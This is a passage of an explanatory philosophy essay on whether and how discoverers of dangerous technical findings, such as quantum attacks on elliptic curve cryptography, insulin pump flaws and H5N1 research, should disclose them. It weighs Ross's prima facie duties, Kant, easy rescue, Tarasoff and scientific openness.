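# The duty to disclose dangerous technical findings, and when the duty to protect life overrides it

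## What are a prima facie duty and a dangerous finding?

People who discover a serious technical danger, such as a flaw in software that millions run or a way to make a virus spread more easily, have to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and how much to say. Many would say they have a duty to speak. They also have a duty to protect life, and the two duties can conflict, because the facts that help one person guard against a danger may help another exploit it.

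A group led from Google's quantum computing laboratory faced this choice in 2026. It had found a way to break elliptic curve cryptography, the mathematics that secures Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and much ordinary web traffic, with a much smaller quantum computer than previously thought necessary. Nobody had yet built a machine large enough, but the group estimated that the attack would need under half a million physical qubits (the machine's basic hardware units), nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates, and calculated that it would then take minutes. Publishing everything would give thieves the method in advance, but saying nothing would leave the coins' owners believing they had more time than they did to move to new cryptography, which is slow work for a whole currency. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and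 colleagues (2026) announced how large a machine the attack requires, urged everyone affected to change their cryptography without delay, and withheld the quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack.

Consequentialists would judge that decision by its results. They hold that the right act is whichever one brings about the best state of affairs, so the group should have published the circuits only if no alternative would have done more good. Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the total good they produce. In a standard test case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If the killing would have no other relevant effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it, but a deontologist does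 not. Deontologists disagree about how firm such prohibitions are. Rawling, in *Deontology*, distinguishes absolute constraints, which hold whatever is at stake, from threshold constraints, which no longer hold when, say, thousands of innocent people would otherwise die.

### Ross's list of duties

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who also edited the standard English translation of Aristotle, worked out a form of deontology that expects duties to conflict. Kant had held that certain duties, such as telling the truth, admit no exceptions. G. E. Moore had held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought both views too simple. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and can help the victims of an accident only by breaking the promise. Nearly everyone thinks that person should help. Moore would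 explain this by the greater good that helping does. Ross's explanation is that two separate duties apply, keeping promises and relieving distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty". He gave a provisional list of seven:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including implicit ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that people give by entering into conversation;
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done;
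- gratitude: returning the services others have done;
- justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people merit;
- beneficence: making other people's condition better;
- self-improvement: making oneself more virtuous or more intelligent;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete. Later in the same chapter he folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which left five duties.

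A prima facie duty is a real moral consideration that settles what one must do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. The duty proper is what one ought to do after weighing all the prima facie duties in the situation. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests something that looks like a duty at first sight and may turn out to be an illusion, whereas he meant a fact about the situation. He compared this to physics, where gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it.

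One duty can override another without cancelling it. Someone who breaks the appointment to help at the accident does the right thing but still owes the friend something. Ross thought such a person would feel "compunction", though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to the friend somehow. Similarly, a scientist who rightly keeps a method secret may still owe something to the people who would have learned from it.

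Ross's main argument against Moore uses an example in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help B, who was promised nothing, would produce 1,001. If only the total matters, one must break the promise, but Ross doubted that anyone who thought about it would agree. Utilitarians answer that broken promises also damage trust, so the totals are never that close. Ross replied that the problem returns if B's benefit is increased until breaking the promise produces slightly more good, even after counting the damage to trust.

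The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) recounts the objections that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge raised against Ross in 1932. Pickard-Cambridge observed that people stop feeling bound by promises that have lost their point, such as a promise to restring a violin for someone who has since become too ill to play. Ross answered that both parties had assumed the promise would lapse in such a case. He came close to conceding that good results help determine what a promise covers, but it does not follow that only results matter. A researcher who has promised a software company a month's silence about a flaw would not normally think that a slight gain elsewhere released her from that promise.

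Ross had no formula for weighing prima facie duties against each other. He thought that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of weight, but otherwise he quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." He admitted that such judgements are highly fallible and that whoever makes one takes "a moral risk". But he held that non-maleficence is "prima facie more binding" than beneficence, noting that most people would condemn killing one person to save another, or stealing money to give to the poor. This is a strong presumption, not a fixed ranking, since Ross accepted in his later work that a good can justify a harm it very substantially outweighs.

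Critics thought this was hardly a theory. H. W. B. Joseph protested in 1931 that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations", and forty years later John Rawls called a view with no criteria for weighing its own principles "half a conception". Critics complained that the list is arbitrary and that it gives no guidance when duties conflict. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (McNaughton, 1996) addresses both complaints.

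McNaughton answers the charge that Ross's list is arbitrary by showing that it contains only basic duties, from which many others derive. The duty not to lie, for example, derives from fidelity (speakers implicitly promise to say what they think) and from non-maleficence (lies usually injure someone). In the card game Cheat, where the rules call for lying and nobody is harmed, a lie is arguably not even prima facie wrong. Critics can therefore argue for removing a duty from the list by deriving it from another, or for adding one by showing that it derives from none already there. McNaughton adds that ethics can have five basic duties and still be systematic, just as Euclid's geometry is systematic with five axioms. The reply is a good one, and it matters for disclosure, which is not on Ross's list. If there is a duty to disclose dangers, it must derive from the duties on the list. Where none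 of those applies, there is no duty to disclose that could be overridden, and nothing is owed afterwards.

McNaughton has less to offer on guidance. He points out that the distinction between the duties already explains many verdicts. Killing one person to save one other yields no net good, so the duty not to harm decides the matter without any extra weight. If non-maleficence does carry extra weight, a large enough good may still override it. McNaughton also considers a stronger reading, on which some harms, such as killing an innocent child, are so grave that no good could outweigh them. That would place something very like an absolute prohibition inside a theory of prima facie duties. But two careful people may still weigh the same considerations differently, and Ross has no way to settle which of them is right. Ross replied that Moore's followers are no better off, because anyone who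 believes in more than one kind of good has to compare, say, knowledge with pleasure, and has no formula for that either. The reply is fair, because a consequentialist deciding whether to publish a dangerous result must also rely on judgement to weigh scientific knowledge against the risk of deaths.

### Existing hazards and new means of harm

A dangerous finding is a technical result that could help someone cause serious harm, or that reveals a serious harm people are already exposed to. Many such findings are dual use, meaning they can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization warns in its guide *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many life scientists may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential.

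The label "dual use" covers two different situations. A flaw in a widely used program is an existing hazard. The program's users are exposed whether or not anyone writes about the flaw, and a criminal may already have found it. A technique for building a more dangerous virus, or for cloning a stranger's voice from a recording, is a new means of harm. Before the research, that harm was impossible or harder, so discoverers who keep quiet leave other people about as safe as they were, at least until someone else finds the same thing.

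Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why arguments for disclosing software flaws may not apply to other research. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw entirely and reaches most users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection. These conditions favour disclosure, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare. Defenders might be able to do little with a paper on how to manufacture a novel virus, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (their example is HIV). When AI researchers argued in 2019 over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI at first held back, they borrowed heavily from the vocabulary of software security. Shevlane and Dafoe warned them against assuming that that field's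 conclusions applied to AI.

But some existing hazards are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The weakness was already in the locks of many hotels and offices, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some findings both reveal an existing hazard and create a new means of attack. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break elliptic curve cryptography, so Babbush and colleagues revealed how exposed people already were, but their circuits were also more effective for an attack than any published before.

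### What to disclose, and to whom

A discoverer usually has more options than publishing or not publishing. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) treats what researchers release, when they release it and who receives it as separate decisions. A warning tells people that a danger exists and what they can do about it. Full disclosure adds the evidence for the danger and the method of causing the harm, so that others can reproduce the finding. Withholding means keeping back some or all of this information, temporarily or permanently.

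In most of science, giving the evidence for a result means giving the method, because other scientists believe a result when they can repeat it. The quantum group separated the two with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing others that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The proof lets outsiders confirm, without seeing the circuits, that the group has one that uses 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million basic operations and another that uses 1,450 qubits and 70 million operations. The group had a particular reason to support its claim this way, because a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that someone will soon be able to break it can do damage even if it is false.

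The method is usually the most dangerous thing to release, and the more complete it is, the less skill an attacker needs. People who could never have followed a paper may be able to use a finished program based on it. News that a danger exists may also give someone the idea of exploiting it, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. For example, a fraudster may not have thought of using a cloned voice on the telephone. But they note that staying quiet has risks too, since telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public worries. Even defensive advice can help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system whose design shows how to avoid detection.

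A discoverer can disclose each of these to four audiences: those who can fix the danger, those at risk from it, other researchers, and everyone. The fixer of a software flaw is usually a single company, which makes coordinated disclosure workable. Under coordinated disclosure, the discoverer tells the company first and the public after an agreed time. Restricted access limits a finding or an AI model to approved users.

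In other cases, the audiences are harder to separate. Only building owners could replace their master-key locks. They were also the people at risk, and there was no practical way to reach them all without reaching burglars too. Bitcoin has no company to issue a patch, and any change to it needs broad agreement among the people who run it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that as many as 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and exposed, some because their owners have lost the keys, and no upgrade to new cryptography will protect those. Other researchers can check the evidence and devise defences, but each one who learns the method could also pass it on.

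Publishing a finding also informs attackers, though some gain more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that those who gain most are skilled enough to use the finding but could not have made it themselves. Where there are many such people, a discoverer can still disclose selectively, giving the method to whoever can repair the fault, practical advice to the people exposed, and only a warning to the public until the repair is done.

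## Why would anyone have a duty to disclose a danger?

A duty to disclose could be built from the duties on Ross's list in the same way he built the duty to obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he traced that duty to gratitude (citizens have benefited from their country's laws), fidelity (by staying where others expect them to obey, they have in effect promised to) and beneficence (the laws serve the general good). A duty of this kind is stronger for some people than for others. A lifelong resident has all three reasons to obey, while a newly arrived tourist has promised almost nothing and has little to be grateful for.

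Suppose an insulin pump's radio link has a flaw that would let a stranger change the dose. The company that makes the pump, a hobbyist who finds the flaw at home, and a university engineer who finds it during publicly funded research may all know the same facts, but they do not all have the same duty to the patients.

### Kant on silence

Kant held that lying is always wrong, but he did not think keeping quiet was a kind of lying, so his ban on lying does not by itself create a duty to disclose a danger. In 1791 Maria von Herbert, an Austrian admirer of his philosophy, wrote to him in despair because she had confessed a long-standing lie to the man she loved and had lost his love. In his draft reply, which Langton (1992) prints in *Duty and Desolation*, Kant distinguished reticence from dishonesty. A reticent person tells the truth but not all of it, while a liar says what he knows to be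 false. Kant thought that lying violated a duty to oneself even when it did no harm. He had already applied the distinction to himself in a 1766 letter, which Mahon (2003) quotes in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*. Kant admitted there that he had many convictions he would never have the courage to voice, but added that he would never say anything he did not believe. Mahon argues that Kant's ban on lying is narrower than most readers suppose.

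Langton objects to the distinction, and her account of deception suggests why. On that account, deceiving people makes it impossible for them to agree to what the deceiver is doing, and so uses them merely as a means. Some silences have the same effect. Patients who do not know that strangers can reach their pumps cannot agree to that risk, and a company that keeps quiet to protect its sales is using them. Mahon defended Kant's distinction in *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), arguing that a lie is always deceptive, whereas leaving someone ignorant need not be deceptive and may not be wrong. Both can be right, because silence falls outside Kant's absolute ban but may still be wrong for some other reason. A company that tells customers its pumps are secure when it knows otherwise is lying, not just keeping silent.

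Kant also proposed a test for policies in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), his essay on how states might end war. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person acting could not publicly state the principle behind it. A ruler who intends to drop any treaty that becomes inconvenient cannot say so, because nobody would then sign one with him. Similarly, a company that hides any fault likely to hurt sales could not announce that policy without defeating it. But an engineer loses nothing by announcing that she tells manufacturers first and keeps the details back until they have made repairs. The test therefore allows people to keep facts secret, provided they are open about when and why they do it.

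Kant pointed out that passing the test does not prove a policy just, since someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. For example, the only supplier of a vital pump could admit to hiding faults and still keep its customers. The test is also harder for the weak to pass. Kant used it to condemn rebellion against a tyrant, because rebels, unlike the tyrant, have to hide their plans.

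### Those who make or sell the hazard

The company has the strongest duty to speak. Its duty of non-maleficence is not to injure its customers, and it risks injuring them whenever it sells a pump that it knows strangers can access. A warning at least lets buyers refuse the pump or switch off the radio. If the company learns of the flaw only after the sale, it may also have a duty of reparation. Ross tied reparation to earlier wrongs, so a company that had taken every reasonable care might deny that it had anything to make up for. But people would still be wearing its pumps, and the company could hardly deny having a part in an injury that a warning would have prevented.

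Ross gave non-maleficence and reparation more weight than the general duty to do good, so a manufacturer needs a substantial reason to stay silent, more than a slight gain in overall good. But these duties apply only to those who helped create the danger, and the hobbyist who finds the flaw has neither harmed nor wronged the patients.

The philosopher Thomas Carson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Ross's ranking. He uses a version of the golden rule to argue that sellers have a prima facie duty to warn buyers of hazards in what they sell. Sellers who think it permissible to leave buyers ignorant of a hazard must, to be consistent, accept the same treatment for themselves and the people they care about, and hardly any would. Carson does not think sellers must volunteer everything a buyer would need to make the best choice. That seems right, because most buyers can accept having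 to compare prices themselves, but not having to find out by accident that a product can kill them. The same reasoning limits what the company should say. Patients would want to know that a stranger can access the pump and how to prevent it, but they would not want the company to publish a program for gaining access.

Scientists can also create hazards. Non-maleficence applies directly to a laboratory that finds a way to make a virus spread more easily. But there may be nobody to warn until somebody uses the method, and the same duty that requires the pump company to disclose a danger gives the laboratory a reason to keep the method secret.

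### Warning as an easy rescue

The hobbyist didn't make, sell or promise anything, so her main reason to speak is the duty of beneficence. Ross gave this duty less weight than most of the others he listed, but even a weak duty is decisive when there is little reason not to act on it, and a warning may take only an email.

Some philosophers treat easy help of this kind as a duty in its own right. T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, defends a Rescue Principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It says that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad or relieve someone's dire plight when doing so takes only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Past sacrifices count, so the principle does not demand endless help. Scanlon thinks that we owe people useful information even when the stakes are lower. If I know something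 that would save you a great deal of work, it would be wrong to keep it from you out of indifference. Indifference would be a much worse excuse for not warning someone about a possibly fatal dose of insulin.

Medical geneticists face the question regularly. A researcher who sequences a patient's genome to find the cause of a kidney disease may notice a variant that puts the patient at risk of something unrelated, such as a heart condition. Geneticists call this an unsolicited finding. They increasingly agree that researchers should disclose such findings, at least when the disease is serious and something can be done about it, but they disagree about why.

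Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, appeal to a duty of easy rescue. They set two conditions: the burden on the rescuer must be reasonably bearable, and the expected benefit to others must be large compared with that burden. Under the first condition, nobody has to make a major sacrifice, however much good it would do. The second depends on both the size of the benefit and the chance of achieving it, so if pressing a button gave a one in sixty chance of saving a life, everyone should press it. A rescuer can also fulfil the duty through others, as a passer-by does by calling an ambulance and the hobbyist does by emailing the pump company.

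The rival explanation is ancillary care, the help that researchers owe their participants beyond what the study calls for. On Henry Richardson's version, participants give up some of their privacy, and in return researchers owe them help with the medical needs that come to light as a result. This duty is much narrower than easy rescue, because it binds researchers only towards their own participants and covers only what they happen to find, since searching further would usually intrude more on participants' privacy. Easy rescue binds everybody, and Koplin and colleagues argue that it can require researchers to search for findings. They accept the odd consequence that a stranger with genetic data from an ancestry website has the same claim in principle. In practice, they say, the cost of serving the general public and the poorer quality of the data would usually defeat that claim.

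Koplin and colleagues point out that the two explanations are compatible, because researchers can have special duties to participants and still owe everyone an easy rescue. But the difference matters for dangerous findings. Most people who depend on a piece of software have never met whoever discovers its flaws, so they have a claim to a warning under easy rescue but not under ancillary care.

People at risk are not owed unlimited effort. Koplin and colleagues concede that searching genomes for unrelated risks is currently too burdensome to count as an easy rescue, even if reporting what turns up is not. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist who finds a flaw in one pump should report it but need not test other pumps. If the company threatens to sue her, reporting is no longer easy and the duty weakens.

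The duty does not lapse just because someone else should be dealing with the problem. Koplin and colleagues imagine a lifeguard who says he is too tired to save a drowning child. The lifeguard has the greater duty, but anyone else on the beach who can easily save the child must do so. Similarly, if the company ignores the hobbyist's email, she should try the regulator. Having reported another flaw last week does not excuse her either, unless the reports together have become more than she can reasonably bear.

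A mistaken warning can also do harm. A woman who is told that she has a dangerous variant of the gene BRCA2 may have her ovaries removed, and geneticists may later reclassify the variant as harmless. The more drastic the precautions people are likely to take, the better the evidence should be before anyone warns them.

The principle of easy rescue also gives little guidance about people other than the rescuer and the rescued. Koplin and colleagues weigh what the rescuer gives up against what the other person gains. That is reasonable when the rescue means throwing someone a life preserver, which endangers nobody. Publishing a program that changes insulin doses might help some patients test their pumps, but it might also get other patients killed, so it would not be an easy rescue even if the publisher gave up almost nothing.

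### Promises, roles and fair shares

Fidelity can require more than a warning, because people can promise more than that. An AI developer that has publicly promised to report dangerous abilities in its models owes the public those reports, and needs a strong reason to withhold them. How much it owes depends on what it promised. Implicit promises count too. In a passage that Mahon quotes, Ross suggested that people who write a book purporting to be history promise, by doing so, not to tell lies in it. A company that publishes a safety report arguably makes a similar promise that it has not left out the worst danger it knows of.

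The university engineer's duty is less definite. Taxpayers paid for her research, presumably on the understanding that it would serve them, so she has a reason the hobbyist lacks to tell them about the flaw. But unless the terms of her grant cover dangerous results, nobody can say exactly what she promised. Her promises may also conflict. The philosopher Marcus Singer objected to deriving truthfulness from promises because promises can conflict with each other in a way that truths never can. If the engineer promised her funder to publish and promised the pump company to keep its secrets, fidelity does not settle which promise she should break.

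John Forge, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists have duties simply because of the job they do. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), he compares a train guard with a bystander. If a carriage door is open, we hope the bystander will close it, but we blame the guard if he leaves it open and someone is hurt. Forge calls this role responsibility, and he thinks scientists have it because science affects people profoundly and not always for the better. They must therefore try to foresee harmful uses of their work, and they may be to blame for harms they should have foreseen. Forge answers the objection that nobody can predict where research will lead by saying that some of it is predictable. Scientists already list the useful applications of their work when they apply for funding, and he sees no reason why they could not consider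 the harmful ones too.

The comparison with the guard is inexact because a guard accepts a job that includes checking the doors, while few scientists have knowingly accepted a duty to look out for misuse. But institutions are beginning to make this duty part of the job. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, examined eight codes of conduct and found that their rules for life scientists include reporting and documenting risks. A scientist who agrees to work under such a code has a duty of fidelity to follow it. That duty may not require publication, since the codes also include rules on protecting sensitive data. Forge thinks scientists should inform a network of respected colleagues when open publication is too risky.

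Justice, which Ross eventually treated as part of beneficence, adds the least to the duty to disclose. It mainly affects whom to warn, so it binds whoever decides how a warning spreads. The patients have done nothing to deserve the risk, and a company that warned only its biggest customers would leave the others to bear it for no good reason. A similar complaint in genomics is that screening only people who happen to join a study leaves everyone else without the benefit. The remedy in both cases is to tell more people, though those who can repair the fault may need to hear first.

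### A court's rule and an intelligence directive

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in California. According to her parents' lawsuit, he had told his psychologist at a University of California hospital two months earlier that he was going to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The hospital's director of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

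In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that the parents of a woman killed by a patient could sue his therapists for failing to warn. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning them, telling the police or taking other steps. Therapists should break a patient's confidence only when necessary, and then as discreetly as they can.

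The duty applies to few people, because the common law generally doesn't require anyone to warn others about what a third person may do. The court relied on an exception for those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, as the therapists had with their patient. It held that the police officers had no such relationship and so had no duty to warn Tarasoff, although they had made Poddar promise to keep away from her. Anyone who believes in a duty of easy rescue will think the officers should have telephoned her anyway.

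The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that some needless warnings are acceptable because other warnings may save lives. This is persuasive when the warning goes privately to one person who can easily take precautions, but less so for a public alarm that may lead thousands of patients to stop using a pump they need. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to blaming therapists for failing to predict violence when psychiatry had no reliable way to do so. His objection also applies to Forge's claim that scientists are responsible for what they should have foreseen. It is fair to blame them for missing a misuse that competent colleagues would have spotted, but not for missing one that nobody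 in the field could have anticipated.

American intelligence agencies have a broader duty on paper. *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) traces the principle back several decades, but the Director of National Intelligence formally established the duty only in July 2015, in Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). The directive requires an agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners and people with whom the agency has no prior relationship.

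The directive lists six grounds on which an agency may decide not to warn:

- the victim, or whoever protects the victim, already knows of the threat;
- the victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict;
- the agency reasonably believes that the victim commits or directly supports terrorism, traffics drugs, carries out assassinations or takes part in other violent crime;
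- a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- the information came from a friendly foreign government, and a warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- there is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

These are only examples, and each agency can add others it considers appropriate. But the directive also makes it harder for an agency to avoid a warning out of convenience. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible and specific, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. If it is unclear whether a threat qualifies and no ground for waiver applies, the agency should warn. It must record its reasons whenever it decides not to warn. When it does warn, it leaves out whatever would identify its sources and methods, and it may deliver the message anonymously if necessary.

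Agencies use this approach to protect secrets about how they learned of a threat, whereas the engineer's secrets are about how to carry one out. But the directive shows that an organisation can tell people what they need to know to protect themselves without telling them everything it knows. Its main weakness is that outsiders cannot enforce it. It gives victims no legal right to a warning, and those whom an agency decides not to warn may never find out. It also would not cover most dangerous findings, because a flaw that exposes millions of people to an unknown attacker is not a specific threat to kill, injure or kidnap anyone.

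### Are there only duties not to harm?

Bernard Gert, an American moral philosopher whose theory Forge largely adopts, would deny that the hobbyist owes anyone a warning. In his theory, moral rules forbid harming people, while preventing harm is a moral ideal that people should be encouraged, but not required, to pursue. Forge defends the distinction by arguing that people can be impartial in avoiding harm but not in helping, because nobody can help everyone and so whoever helps has to favour some people over others. The common law generally imposes no duty to warn, which fits this view well.

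Even if Gert is right, most of the case for disclosure still holds. His rules include keeping promises and doing one's duty, by which he chiefly means the duties of one's job or position. The pump company would still have to warn its customers to avoid harming them, and scientists would still have to report dangers if their jobs require it. Only people who had no part in the danger, no job that required them to report it and no promise to do so would be free to say nothing.

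The argument from impartiality is also weaker for warnings than for other kinds of help. Money given to one charity cannot go to another, but a public notice can reach every patient. The argument is stronger against a duty to search for hazards, since nobody has time to look for all of them.

Ross would have rejected Gert's view for a simpler reason. He treated the considered convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science, and would discard one only if it conflicted with others that better survived reflection. Most people are convinced that someone who lets strangers die to save herself the trouble of writing an email has done wrong. Gert can say that she has fallen short of an ideal, but that seems too mild, and the appeal to impartiality is not strong enough to overturn the conviction. However much worse it is to do harm than to allow it,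 allowing it is plainly bad enough that she has a duty to write the email.

### Warnings and methods

The duty to warn is strong because several of Ross's duties support it and few considerations usually oppose it. It is strongest for the company, which needs a grave reason to stay silent. The engineer must consider her grant and perhaps a code of conduct as well as the patients' safety. The hobbyist's duty rests only on beneficence, so she may be excused if warning would require a serious sacrifice, but not if it would merely be inconvenient.

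There are also reasons to reveal the method. The company may need it to repair the pump, other engineers may need it to check the claim, and the engineer may have promised her funder that she would publish. But repair and checking seldom require telling anyone beyond the particular people doing them. The promise to publish probably doesn't cover the method either. Ross thought that a promise can lapse when a condition both parties took for granted fails to hold, and taxpayers who fund research on insulin pumps are unlikely to expect it to publish instructions for killing patients. Scientists' freedom to publish does not give the engineer a duty to do so. Non-maleficence, which gives the company its strongest reason to warn, also forbids giving strangers the means to do harm.

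People can therefore fulfil a duty to warn while withholding the method. *The dual use of research ethics committees*, an article on biosecurity, lists both informing public authorities and not publishing among the duties scientists may have. The engineer would normally give the company the full details, tell patients how to protect themselves and say publicly that the flaw exists. If the company denied the flaw, she might have to demonstrate the attack to a regulator, or to independent engineers whose judgement patients would trust. She would need a reason to think these steps would not be enough before publishing the program itself.

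## Does scientific freedom settle whether to publish?

The university engineer who found the flaw in the insulin pump might object to this weighing, arguing that scientists are free to publish what they find and that secrecy is contrary to the spirit of science. Many scientists would agree. Even J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the secret laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, thought that nobody could be a scientist without placing the highest value on sharing knowledge (quoted in Satyanarayana, 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*).

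### What openness is for

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic description of this norm in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He called it "communism", meaning the common ownership of knowledge, and listed it as one of four norms that scientists hold each other to. He argued that every discovery builds on other people's work and so belongs to the whole community. The discoverer can claim recognition for it but no special right to control its use. Merton's example of someone who broke the norm is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but felt that such a man was "selfish and anti-social". Merton took this disapproval as evidence that the norm is a moral one, since Cavendish had nothing to gain from his silence and people condemned it anyway.

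Merton was describing what scientists believe, and the belief alone doesn't show that they are right. But he also explained that the norm lets other people test findings, which they must do before those findings count as the certified knowledge science aims at. Merton thought that this scrutiny, more than any unusual honesty among scientists, explained why fraud was rare.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that openness also makes progress possible. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, hardly any will fit together. The helpers have to work in sight of one another so that each can respond when someone else places a piece. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results. If a central authority told them all what to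 do, the group could be no more intelligent than that authority.

Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer research towards useful ends, because its uses are too hard to foresee. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he concluded. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

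This is a strong argument against telling scientists which problems to study, but a weaker one for publishing every result. Einstein could not have known in 1905 how others would use relativity, whereas the engineer knows exactly what a program for changing insulin doses does. Polanyi himself approved of journals rejecting implausible papers, a practice he called censorship. Although he was concerned with quality rather than danger, his position shows that freedom to choose one's research need not include a right to publish it in a journal.

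The dispute over bird flu research tested how much openness science needs. In 2011 two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. The virus had reportedly killed 59% of the people known to have caught it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, first recommended publishing the studies without their full methods, then approved revised versions of both papers in March 2012.

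Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist, asks in *Great Expectations* (2013) whether scientific freedom justified publishing the methods. He finds that science needs openness so that researchers can check results, build on them and get credit for their discoveries. Approved scientists could have checked these results privately. Letting any laboratory check them would have been dangerous, because each one that recreated the virus might have let it escape. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, produced reliable new physics and metallurgy in secret. A scientist's claim to credit could not outweigh the risk of a pandemic.

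Evans is most convincing about checking results, which the quantum group's zero-knowledge proof let everyone do. Building on secret results is harder. The Manhattan Project could do it because a wartime government brought many scientists together and let them share at least some of their work. A virologist at a small university who never hears of a method cannot use it to design a vaccine. So withholding a method does harm even when approved experts have access to it, and how much depends on how many of the people who could use it are left out.

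Scientists do not treat openness as absolute in other contexts either. They keep their research subjects' identities secret, even if revealing those identities would advance knowledge. *Value pluralism in research integrity* cites an Australian code of conduct under which researchers should share their findings openly, and a Brazilian one under which they should keep a team's results confidential until publication. Commercial interests also limit what scientists share. *"Open science" meets commercial realities* (2025), a study of synthetic biologists in Australia, describes "sharing by not sharing", in which some researchers meet the requirement to publish while revealing little of use.

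### A right to publish and a duty to publish

When the engineer says she is free to publish, she may mean that she has a liberty to publish, so that she does nothing wrong by publishing. Or she may mean that she has a claim against interference, so that other people would wrong her by stopping or punishing her. Neither implies a duty to publish, which would make it wrong for her not to publish. Adults are at liberty to marry and have a claim that nobody prevent them, but they have no duty to marry.

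A claim against interference does not imply a liberty, because people can have a right to do something they ought not to do. A newspaper may act wrongly by printing a cruel story about a grieving family, even if the government must not stop it. Similarly, it might be wrong for a government to censor a paper that its author ought not to have published.

Laws that protect research mainly create claims of this sort. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* cites Germany's constitution, which guarantees freedom of research, and a 1985 American policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. International treaties also protect scientific freedom. These rules limit what governments may do to scientists, but they don't determine how scientists should use their freedom.

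Einstein seems to have thought that scientific freedom does settle whether to publish. In a passage on his memorial in Washington, he defines academic freedom as a right to search for the truth and to publish and teach it. He adds that this right "implies also a duty" not to conceal any part of what one has recognised to be true. The bioethicist David Resnik uses the lines about this duty as the epigraph to *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication*.

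The duty to publish doesn't follow from the right, but it could follow from what scientists owe for using other people's work. If Merton is correct that every scientist draws on a common stock of knowledge, then scientists owe something in return, which Ross would call a duty of gratitude. This gives nearly all scientists a real reason to publish, but the duty is only prima facie, so other duties can override it. Einstein may also have been thinking of scientists who report only the part of the truth that suits them, but a scientist who openly withholds a method isn't deceiving anyone.

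### Douglas on scientific isolationism

A scientist could still argue that she need not think about misuse at all. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines this view in detail. He begins by defining the dual-use problem, which arises when three conditions hold:

- someone is considering a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or spread it more widely;
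- people could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways;
- the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible.

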